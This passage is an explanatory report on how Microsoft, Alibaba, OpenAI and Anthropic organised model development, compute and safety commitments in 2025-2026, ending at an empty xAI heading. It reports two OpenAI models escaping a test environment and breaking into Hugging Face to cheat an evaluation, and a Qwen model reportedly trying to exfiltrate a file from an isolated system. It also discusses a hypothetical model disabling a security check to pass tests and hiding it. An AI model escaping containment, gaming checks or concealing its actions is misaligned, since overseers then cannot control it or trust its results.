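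The companies announced those terms on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised itself as a more conventional business. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, then worth roughly $135 billion. It kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that OpenAI develops after reaching AGI. If OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, an independent expert panel must verify the claim. Microsoft can now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, though a compute limit still applies if it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to reach AGI first. The companies set that limit well above the size of the systems then in use.

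The agreement also gave OpenAI more freedom to choose who supplies its computing power, because Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. The agreement gave Microsoft several years to build a lab while products such as Copilot keep running on OpenAI's models. That should reduce the pressure on Microsoft to release a weak or badly tested model of its own.

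Nine days later, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team that he would lead. He said its aim was "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people and stays under their control.

### The March 2026 split

On 17 March 2026 Nadella divided Suleyman's job. Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, took over design, product, growth and engineering for both the consumer and business versions of Copilot. Suleyman kept the models and the superintelligence team. Both would report to Nadella, and Andreou would also have a "dotted line" to Suleyman, a weaker reporting link that lets a manager advise without having the final say. Microsoft published Nadella's and Suleyman's messages to staff in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*.

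Suleyman presented the change as his own wish. He wrote that he had come to Microsoft to create superintelligence and could now put all his energy into it, and Nadella wrote that the two had worked towards the plan for some time. GeekWire described the change as narrowing Suleyman's role. Copilot's results also gave Nadella a reason to want a new manager. The business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, had 15 million paying users, about 3% of the people who used Microsoft's office software, and Copilot's share of chatbot use worldwide was in the low single digits. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence*, Nadella had also told engineering managers that some of Copilot's connections to email "don't really work". Both explanations can be true, as with Hassabis's move five months later.

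The split also marked a change in Nadella's view of models. The Decoder notes that he had once expected them to become a commodity that companies could buy from the cheapest supplier. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were building products that could take over work inside Microsoft's own software, and Microsoft had adapted Anthropic's technology for its Copilot Cowork product. An outside supplier whose model ran the central processes of Office would have a great deal of power over Microsoft's prices and plans.

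Google and Meta had moved products closer to their labs, while Microsoft separated them, which has an advantage for safety. Andreou's group could refuse a Microsoft model that was not good enough and use OpenAI's or Anthropic's instead, so a second set of managers had to choose the model before it reached Copilot's users. Hassabis had no such check when he ran both Gemini and its app. But a product group will mostly judge a model on quality, speed and price. It has no special skill in detecting whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and it would lose business if it turned down a strong model for that reason.

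### Compute promised and compute allocated

Nadella wrote that Microsoft was "doubling down" on superintelligence with "the talent and compute" to build models that improve its products. Suleyman wrote that Microsoft's "long-term frontier scale compute roadmap" was now "locked", giving his team everything it needed to build models as good as any in the world. He expected to deliver them over the next five years.

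Neither man said how many chips the lab would get, when they would arrive or what share of Microsoft's total they would be. "Locked" suggests that Nadella and the finance chief had approved a plan, which is more useful to a lab than a general promise of support. But a plan can change when chips arrive late or customers want more of them, and since Microsoft has not published this one, outsiders cannot check whether the company has kept to it.

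Microsoft trained its first large in-house language model, MAI-1-preview, on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips and released it for testing in August 2025. The Decoder judged that the first large MAI models fell short of the competition. That year Suleyman called the training cluster tiny by industry standards and told employees that he planned much larger ones.

Other parts of Microsoft also had strong claims on its chips. In January 2026 Amy Hood, the finance chief, told analysts that Microsoft was giving new capacity first to its Copilot products and then to research and product development, with the rest going to Azure customers. She said Azure would have grown by more than 40%, rather than the reported 39%, if it had received all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters. This order puts Suleyman's team ahead of cloud customers, which is better treatment than Google's researchers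 complained of that year.

Hood also said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in business that Microsoft's commercial customers had contracted for but not yet received. Microsoft's lab therefore competes for chips with a rival that is also Microsoft's largest known source of future cloud revenue. Unlike the lab, OpenAI has a contract for its capacity, as Google's cloud customers do.

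In both memos, Nadella and Suleyman also promised that the lab would reduce the cost of goods sold (COGS), which for an AI product includes the computing power used to answer each request. This gives the lab good reason to build efficient models for coding, speech or office work before it attempts a scientific breakthrough. The models listed beside Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* fit this pattern. They include a coding model built into GitHub Copilot, a transcription model, and a reasoning model that Microsoft advertises as having a "mid-weight price".

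### Changes after March

By June, Andreou oversaw 11,000 people and was merging the consumer and business teams, according to Constantin (2026) in *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot*. By October, Charles Lamanna was running Office and Copilot, after Nadella had made him one of three executives in charge of the office apps and the Copilot platform in March. Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing The Information, added that people inside Microsoft were discussing Lamanna as a possible successor to Nadella.

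Lamanna had built his reputation by reducing Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI. In the summer of 2025, when customers were complaining about Copilot's work in Excel and PowerPoint, he asked Nadella to pay Anthropic for its models. "At the time, that was heresy," he told The Information. Copilot has since stopped using only OpenAI's models, and software now sends each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft itself. Microsoft's lab therefore has to win work from Lamanna, who has shown he is willing to buy from outside companies.

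By August, Ali Farhadi was leading the superintelligence team on Suleyman's side of the company, while Suleyman remained head of Microsoft AI. Farhadi had previously run the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that he described the team's long-term mission as self-sufficiency.

On 15 October Suleyman told employees that Microsoft had trained a base model, MAI-Base-2, that was stronger than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6, using a quarter of the compute. MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 80 billion of them for each piece of text it processes, which greatly reduces the computation needed to run it. Suleyman said that Microsoft had compared the two models privately, using technical information it held about OpenAI's, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一*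 (2026), which relayed a Business Insider report.

If the comparison is fair, the result is impressive for a lab that had released its first large language model only 14 months earlier. It does not show that Microsoft had a better product, because MAI-Base-2 had finished only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. The test measured how well each model predicted such patterns, and much of what users notice comes from later training. OpenAI also had a newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra, by the end of that month. Microsoft may have needed less compute partly because it knew OpenAI's methods, which few other competitors could lawfully know.

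By making the comparison, Suleyman risked lowering the value of one of Microsoft's largest assets, its stake in OpenAI, which the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) says may be worth more than $100 billion. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models to its cloud customers.

### The draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The draft's main principle is that people must keep meaningful control over AI. It is 37 pages long, and Microsoft spent five to six months on it (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). In an interview with Reuters, Suleyman described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

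Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and it must communicate in ways people can understand. It must not hide its reasoning, which *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) also reports. It must not try to evade human oversight, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out offensive cyber operations, or produce violent or sexually explicit content.

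The most useful rule may be that any violation counts as a failure, even if the model completes its task. Suppose a model has to make a faulty program pass a set of tests, and the quickest way is to switch off a security check. Training that rewards only the test result would teach the model to do this. Under Microsoft's rule, trainers would have to score that attempt as a failure, and a model that stopped and reported the problem would score higher. The rule is hard to apply because trainers have to notice the violation, and a model that learns to hide what it did would still be rewarded. The ban on hidden reasoning is therefore very important to the rest of the code.

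Microsoft linked the timing of its AI code of conduct to recent hacking campaigns by AI agents. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) points out that Microsoft did not mention a July incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. The code covers only Microsoft's MAI models, so it would not have applied to those two. It also covers only some Copilot requests, because Copilot may send one request to a model Microsoft trained under the code and the next to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, which have their own rules.

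The code does not currently bind any release decision. Microsoft published it for public consultation and has not used it to train a model. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it for models developed from 2027 onwards. Even a final version might only guide training. To control releases, it would need a way to measure whether a model complies, a limit on acceptable failure, and someone outside the development team with the authority to hold the model back.

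### The rules that apply to a release

Microsoft already has rules that come closer to this. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025 to meet the promise it made in Seoul, commits the company to testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on deploying a high-risk model, and Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. The framework says more than the draft code about who decides, but the decision still rests with executives of the company that wants the model.

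The older Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook, covers a wider range of products. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Microsoft has rewritten the standard to separate the duties of model developers from those of deployers, and to set different requirements for models, platforms and applications. Separating the two roles suits Microsoft, which has both. It is mainly a deployer when Copilot uses GPT-6, and relies on OpenAI for much of the testing, but it has to do all of the developer's work as well when Copilot uses an MAI model.

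Microsoft made the same distinction in its White House commitments. For OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft (2023) promised only to refer customers to whatever red-teaming results OpenAI made available. For highly capable models that it trained itself, it promised to have independent experts red-team them before release, including tests for dangerous abilities. It has since created an alliance of 18 universities for outside red teaming, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). A finished model built on MAI-Base-2 would be the most demanding test of the promise so far. Outsiders may not be able to judge the result, because Microsoft committed only to sharing a summary with "key stakeholders".

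## Alibaba's Qwen team and its 2026 reorganisation

Alibaba, a Chinese shopping and cloud company, gave away most of the AI models it built, hoping they would bring customers to its cloud. In March 2026 Lin Junyang, the researcher who led development of the Qwen models, resigned while managers were planning to split up his team. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, then took direct charge of the company's AI work. Alibaba has since kept several of its best models closed, but it has also released the weights of a flagship model for the first time.

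### Why Alibaba gave models away

Qwen is a family of models for text, images, speech and code. The team belonged to Tongyi Lab, Alibaba's AI research arm, under Zhou Jingren, who was also chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. Lin had led Qwen since 2022 and reported to Zhou, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026).

From 2023 to early 2026 the team released the weights of more than 400 models, with 500 million to 235 billion parameters. *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* (Cheng), an English version of a report by the Chinese business site 36Kr, gives the fullest explanation of why. Outside developers found faults quickly, which helped the team improve the next version. Companies and universities could choose a model that suited their computers, and some of them later bought services from Alibaba Cloud. Meta had made a similar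 case for releasing Llama, but Alibaba also had a cloud business that could profit from the models' popularity.

The strategy made Qwen popular. By 2025 developers had adapted it into more than 170,000 other models, more than Llama had, according to *周靖人走下主舞台* (正见TrueView, 2026). The following August, China's state-run press called it the world's most downloaded open model (陈, 2026, *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model*).

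Alibaba earns nothing, though, when a company downloads Qwen and runs it on its own machines or on another provider's cloud. Before Lin left, some people at Alibaba were already asking whether free weights reduced its sales of model access, the business site LatePost reported, citing unnamed sources. LatePost also noted that ByteDance, an aggressive competitor in cloud services, kept its models closed, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026).

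### Lin Junyang's resignation

Lin submitted his resignation on 3 March and announced it on X just after midnight. Yu Bowen, who ran post-training, left the same day. Hui Binyuan, who led work on coding models, had gone to Meta in January. Alibaba confirmed Lin's exit in a letter to staff on 5 March, but most explanations for it come from unnamed sources.

According to LatePost and 36Kr, Tongyi Lab planned to divide the Qwen team by function, with separate groups for pre-training, post-training, visual understanding and image generation. It would then merge these groups with others in the lab that did similar work. Lin would have managed much less. He had argued for a year that people working on different stages of training should work more closely together, and his team had begun building its own computing infrastructure instead of relying on a shared platform.

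Both sides had a reasonable argument. Qwen had started making image and speech models although other Tongyi teams already made them, and a company short of chips has good reason to stop duplicating work. Google gave a similar reason for merging its two labs. But a single team can trace a fault in a finished model back to an early stage of training and fix it quickly, whereas separate groups first have to agree on which of them caused it.

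Other tensions may have contributed. LatePost reported that some executives called Qwen3.5, launched in February, a "half-finished product". An unnamed source told the business newspaper Yicai that Lin had been in an internal contest with Steven Hoi, another senior AI researcher at the company (Lu, 2026, *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*). None of this shows that Alibaba wanted Lin to go. 36Kr confirmed that he had submitted his own resignation, which LatePost's sources said surprised the company.

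### Complaints about chips and hiring

Tongyi Lab called an emergency meeting on 4 March, where Wu and other executives took questions from the Qwen team. Staff asked why start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while Alibaba's own researchers were short of chips and had strict hiring quotas. Researchers at Google have made a similar complaint about paying customers. Zhou Jingren replied that resources were tight and that the difference had several historical causes. He mentioned a broader plan but gave no details, according to 36Kr's account of the meeting.

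The team was small for its workload. Cheng writes that its core had just over 100 people, while ByteDance's equivalent group reportedly had close to 2,000. The chip shortage may have been partly organisational. Alibaba's divisions kept their computing resources separate, and only half of the capacity was in use over the Lunar New Year, according to an AI-generated summary of Caixin Global's *Alibaba Overhauls Its AI Strategy in High-Stakes Agent Race* (2026). If that figure is right, some chips were idle only weeks before the researchers complained, and Alibaba could have eased the shortage by pooling them, without buying more.

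Jiang Fang, Alibaba's head of personnel, told the meeting that the company was expanding Qwen and would give it more people and resources. She admitted that managers had explained the changes badly.

Wu made similar promises in a letter the next day. He set up a task force with Zhou and Wu Zeming, the group's chief technology officer, to direct resources from across the company to its main models, according to Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026). He also promised to spend more on research, hire more people and keep the open-source strategy (CnTechPost, 2026, *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures*). He did not say how many chips the team would get or which models would stay open.

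### New reporting lines

On 16 March Alibaba formed a business group called Alibaba Token Hub (ATH), which brought together Tongyi Lab, the Qwen unit, the business that sells access to models, and two other AI units (Reuters, *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group*, 2026). Wu told staff that he would "lead ATH directly" and coordinate the company's AI businesses (Reuters). The change separated these businesses from the cloud division (LexisNexis, *Alibaba's AI strategy shift comes into focus with big bets on agents*).

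Companies usually charge for model access by the token, a short piece of text. The new group therefore put the researchers who gave models away under the same boss as the people who sold access to them. A cloud division can profit from a free model if customers rent its computers to run it, but a business that sells tokens loses a possible sale whenever a customer runs the model elsewhere. The new structure gave Wu's group a stronger reason to keep its best models closed.

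Two more changes moved Zhou Jingren away from work on the models. On 8 April he became chief AI architect on a new technology committee and head of Tongyi, which was now a full business unit. Li Feifei replaced him as Alibaba Cloud's technology chief (CnTechPost, 2026, *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit*). On 8 June Alibaba merged Zhou's unit with another lab to form Token Foundry, which also reported directly to Wu. Zhou became Alibaba's chief scientist and was to set up a new research institute, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (2026).

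正见TrueView argues that Zhou's titles became grander as his power over the models shrank. This is commentary, but the reporting lines support it. Alphabet did much the same with Hassabis two months later. However, it put one of the lab's own researchers in charge, while Alibaba gave control of its models to the group's chief executive.

Wu could now settle a dispute over chips himself, which may have been what the Qwen team needed most. But he also runs a company with large shopping and cloud businesses, so he cannot give the models as much attention as Lin did. Token Foundry had no widely known head of language models until September, when Alibaba gave the job to Liu Dayiheng, according to two employees who spoke to The Information (Osawa, *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*). Liu had worked on Qwen for years and temporarily ran its post-training and coding teams after Lin left (杨,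 2026, *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人*). He had also put the staff's questions to Wu and the other executives in March, so his promotion suggests that Alibaba did not punish the people who had complained.

Alibaba remains sensitive about departures. In November the Qwen team denied a rumour that Zhou Hao, a former Google DeepMind researcher who took over post-training, had left, and said it would sue the rumour's publisher, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026).

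### Open and closed models before and after

Alibaba was keeping its strongest models closed more than a year before Lin resigned. It began the Max line, its top tier, in January 2025 and released no Max weights until August 2026, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. For example, Qwen3-Max was closed, while Qwen3-VL, a smaller model released around the same time, was open (*Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*). The table shows the main releases before and after the resignation.

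| Model | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3-VL | 2025 | Open |
| Four small Qwen3.5 models | 2 March 2026 | Open |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.6-Plus | Spring 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Spring 2026 | Open |
| Qwen3.7-Max | By early June 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 August 2026 | Open within a week, text only |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Open |
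| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Closed at launch |

In the first months after the reorganisation, Alibaba seemed to be moving further towards closed models. It did not release the weights of its two stronger Qwen3.6 models, and it began charging for Qwen Code, a programming tool. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, also from DeepLearning.AI, connects this with the change of leaders and infers that Alibaba now cared more about revenue than reach. The inference about revenue is plausible, but the doubts about free weights and the policy of keeping Max models closed both predated the change of leaders.

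Alibaba then did the opposite and released Qwen3.8-Max as an open model. Competition probably explains this better than the reorganisation. On 16 July the start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which became the strongest open model. Within days Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 and said it was second only to Anthropic's Fable 5, but showed no benchmark results (Constantin, 2026, *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*). The finished model scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 60 for Kimi K3. If Alibaba had kept Qwen3.8-Max closed, developers could still have downloaded a better model from a smaller company.

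Alibaba also limited what it gave away. The free version handles only text and cannot take the million-token prompts that Alibaba's paid service accepts. Hosting companies and makers of coding assistants need a separate licence if their products based on the model earn more than $50 million a year. Just before the weights came out, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan to take a share of large commercial users' revenue.

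The licence targets hosting companies because few other users can run the model. Its 2.4 trillion parameters take up 2.4 terabytes even at one byte each, enough to fill the memory of 30 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people who want to use the free weights will therefore pay a company to run them, and Alibaba wants to be that company or share in its income.

Qwen4-Max went on general sale on 16 November after a five-day preview, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts it with earlier flagships whose weights were open. However, Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model with open weights, so Alibaba had returned to its usual practice of keeping Max weights closed. It also charged a quarter less per token than it had for Qwen3.8-Max,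 which suggests that it wanted to win customers for its paid service.

The reorganisation may have affected speed more than openness. Nusca (2026) points out in *Is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max China's next top AI model?* that Qwen3.8-Max came only two months after Qwen3.7. Wu's promise of more resources could have helped, but Alibaba has not published how many chips the team gained. The new model was also based on Qwen3.5, which the team built under Lin.

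### Safety testing and documents

Qwen releases have usually come with technical reports, which focus on training methods and benchmark scores. The 2024 report on Qwen2 also measured how often the model gave harmful answers about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. In 2025 the team released Qwen3Guard, a set of free models that screen prompts and answers for unsafe content. Both are useful, but neither shows whether a Qwen model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network.

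When DeepLearning.AI reviewed Qwen3.8-Max, people could already download the weights, but Alibaba had not published a technical report or a model card. Meta had at least released Llama 4 with a model card.

With Qwen4-Max, Alibaba spoke more directly about severe risks. It said it had kept training data on defensive tasks, such as finding and repairing software flaws, and removed data meant to improve attacks. Stan reports that it also said it had added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This disclosure is an improvement, but it describes what Alibaba did during training and does not show how well those measures worked. Defensive data also can't be fully separated from offensive data, because attackers need to find flaws too.

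In October Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said that Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test on an isolated system. Cohere competes with Alibaba for business customers, so its finding needs independent confirmation. Because the model is open, anyone with enough computing power can download it and repeat the test.

### What Chinese rules require before launch

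China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. They require companies to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the mainland public a service that can influence public opinion. In practice, officials from the internet regulator also test the model by asking it questions before they allow the service to launch. The Qwen app needs this clearance, so the government can delay its launch, and neither Alibaba's researchers nor its chief executive can overrule that decision.

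A technical standard that became a national standard in November 2025 explains what the assessment should cover. It lists 31 risks, including discrimination, violations of privacy or copyright, and content that threatens state power. The company must prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The model may refuse at most 5% of a second set that it should answer, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything.

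This is a stricter condition for launch than the voluntary promises Google and Meta made in 2023, but it mainly concerns what a chatbot tells the public. A score of 95% would be poor protection against requests for help with a biological weapon, where one good answer could be enough. The rules apply to services for people in mainland China and exempt development work that does not serve them, so they give regulators much less control over a foreign user who downloads Qwen's weights and runs the model abroad.

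Alibaba did not join the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, it and 16 other Chinese companies made domestic safety promises, including to red-team their models and be more open about them. There was no penalty for breaking these promises either. Twenty months later, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max without a model card.

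## Labs without a parent company as a comparison

If a parent company causes hurried releases and weaker safety practice, labs without one should do better. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company, and Elon Musk's lab, xAI, had none until February 2026, when his rocket company, SpaceX, announced that it was buying xAI. The comparison is rough, because people who worry about safety may also be keener to stay independent. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they did not trust its leaders on safety. If Anthropic has a better record, its founders' beliefs may explain it as well as its lack of a parent company does.

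### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all of humanity. OpenAI promised that, over four years, it would devote to this work a fifth (20%) of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a senior researcher, led the team. Both announced in May 2024 that they were leaving, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would fold the work into its wider research.

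In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that six unnamed people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised. OpenAI gave the team far less than that in its quarterly chip budgets and routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. After resigning, Leike publicly confirmed part of this, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%.

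The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips, setting aside 20% of them in each of the four years would have given the team 20,000 chips throughout. Spreading the 20% evenly, at 5% a year, would have given it 5,000. OpenAI could also have provided 1,000 chips in each of the first three years and 17,000 in the last. OpenAI had disbanded the team by May 2024, but under that last schedule it had not yet broken its promise, because most of the compute was not due until 2026.

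Most of the sources said internal politics made the shortage worse. Sutskever, who had voted for Sam Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. One source said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, OpenAI's managers favoured other projects even without a parent company, and the team had the same problem as the coding researchers at Google, who went short because nobody senior enough put their work first.

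OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied on X, thanking Leike and saying that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted more testing of models under development and less theorising about how to make future ones safe. That preference doesn't explain why OpenAI promised the compute or why the team did not get it, though many researchers would defend the preference itself, since nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligent system.

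Kahn's sources stayed anonymous partly because OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this term, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was removing it. DeepMind's staff complained about similar restrictions two years later.

### Release dates at OpenAI

OpenAI has also hurried releases. It gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before the launch in May 2024, according to unnamed sources in Fortune (2024). In 2025, as Google was publishing its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI issued no safety document for GPT-4.1.

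At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess what it could do, then opened it to the public on 9 July 2026, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Officials had treated Anthropic more harshly the month before. Within days of the public release of its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026). Google restricted its release of Gemini 4 Carbon in the autumn. All three companies' models were good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and this mattered more to officials than who owned the lab.

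OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks of new models, but the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to remove that power. Google and Meta have a similar weakness, since the people who want a launch can also make the final decision about its risks.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low, which implied it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

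Anthropic still commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, including software that screens requests and answers for dangerous content, whatever its competitors do. It now presents stricter measures, such as security that could stop a government from stealing its models, as recommendations for the entire industry. The old policy started with strict safeguards and let Anthropic relax them if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

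Anthropic also raised the threshold at which it considers a model's ability to speed up AI research dangerous. Previously, a model reached the threshold if it could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. Now it must be able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Anthropic no longer promises to argue, when a model reaches the lower threshold, that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

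Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the new policy. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and the company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It noted that the research organisation RAND had described its own highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible". Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

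The argument about competitors has some merit, because if Anthropic alone stops, other companies will still build dangerous models, and a less careful one may build the best of them. But every other lab can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will ever stop. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes only collective action will work.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. Williams and Freund are more forgiving, because a footnote in the old policy had always contained the exception for competitors and they had never thought a pause likely. They criticise Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was binding, but they welcome its new Risk Reports. Anthropic must publish these every three to six months to explain the overall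 danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. It writes the reports itself, and outsiders have to review them only in special cases.

Anthropic's decision is not good evidence for the advantages of a parent company, because labs that had one did not keep their promises either. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, as did OpenAI. Some of them made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observes that this voluntary system began to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

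Anthropic has sacrificed a lot for other principles, as when it lost its Pentagon work rather than drop its limits on military use. But its leaders decided that pausing alone would mean sacrificing too much.

### The trust, the founders and the stock market

Anthropic's founders tried to protect safety through the company's structure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a social purpose. A Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the other three seats, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). If the founders cannot reach a majority,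 that share's votes follow those of the public shareholders.

This gives the trust much more power than DeepMind's ethics board ever had. Its trustees are publicly known, and they can change who sits on Anthropic's board. But Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop a launch, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which could take longer than the launch. The four trustees at the time of the filing were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks suited to good corporate governance but much less suited to judging AI safety.

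The founders can also abolish the trust if all seven agree and a majority of the voting shareholders approve. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control. A single founder who sided with the trustees could keep the others from abolishing the trust.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion in the offering and another $26 billion in a private share sale. Public shareholders can never hold more than 49.9% of the vote, so they cannot force the company to release a model. But they can sell their shares, and Anthropic's 5,300 employees, who hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, now see the effect on their own wealth every day. Employees who are not founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day.

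A parent company can reduce this kind of pressure. When Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026, Search, Cloud and advertising kept earning money for Alphabet's shareholders. Anthropic sells little besides its models, so a similar delay would probably hurt its share price much more.

On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and that people could control them, whatever commercial or political pressure the company faced. This sounds similar to a promise the company had dropped nine months earlier. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to build better AI. The filing is a better guide to Anthropic's plans than Amodei's promise, because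 a company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors.

That day, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. Anthropic replied that it had tried to make AI companies compete on safety and remained true to its vision. Most of these complaints are about growth and the race to build stronger models, and they began before the listing. By early December, Anthropic had been public for about two weeks, too short a time to show whether shareholders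 affect what it releases.

### xAI before and after SpaceX

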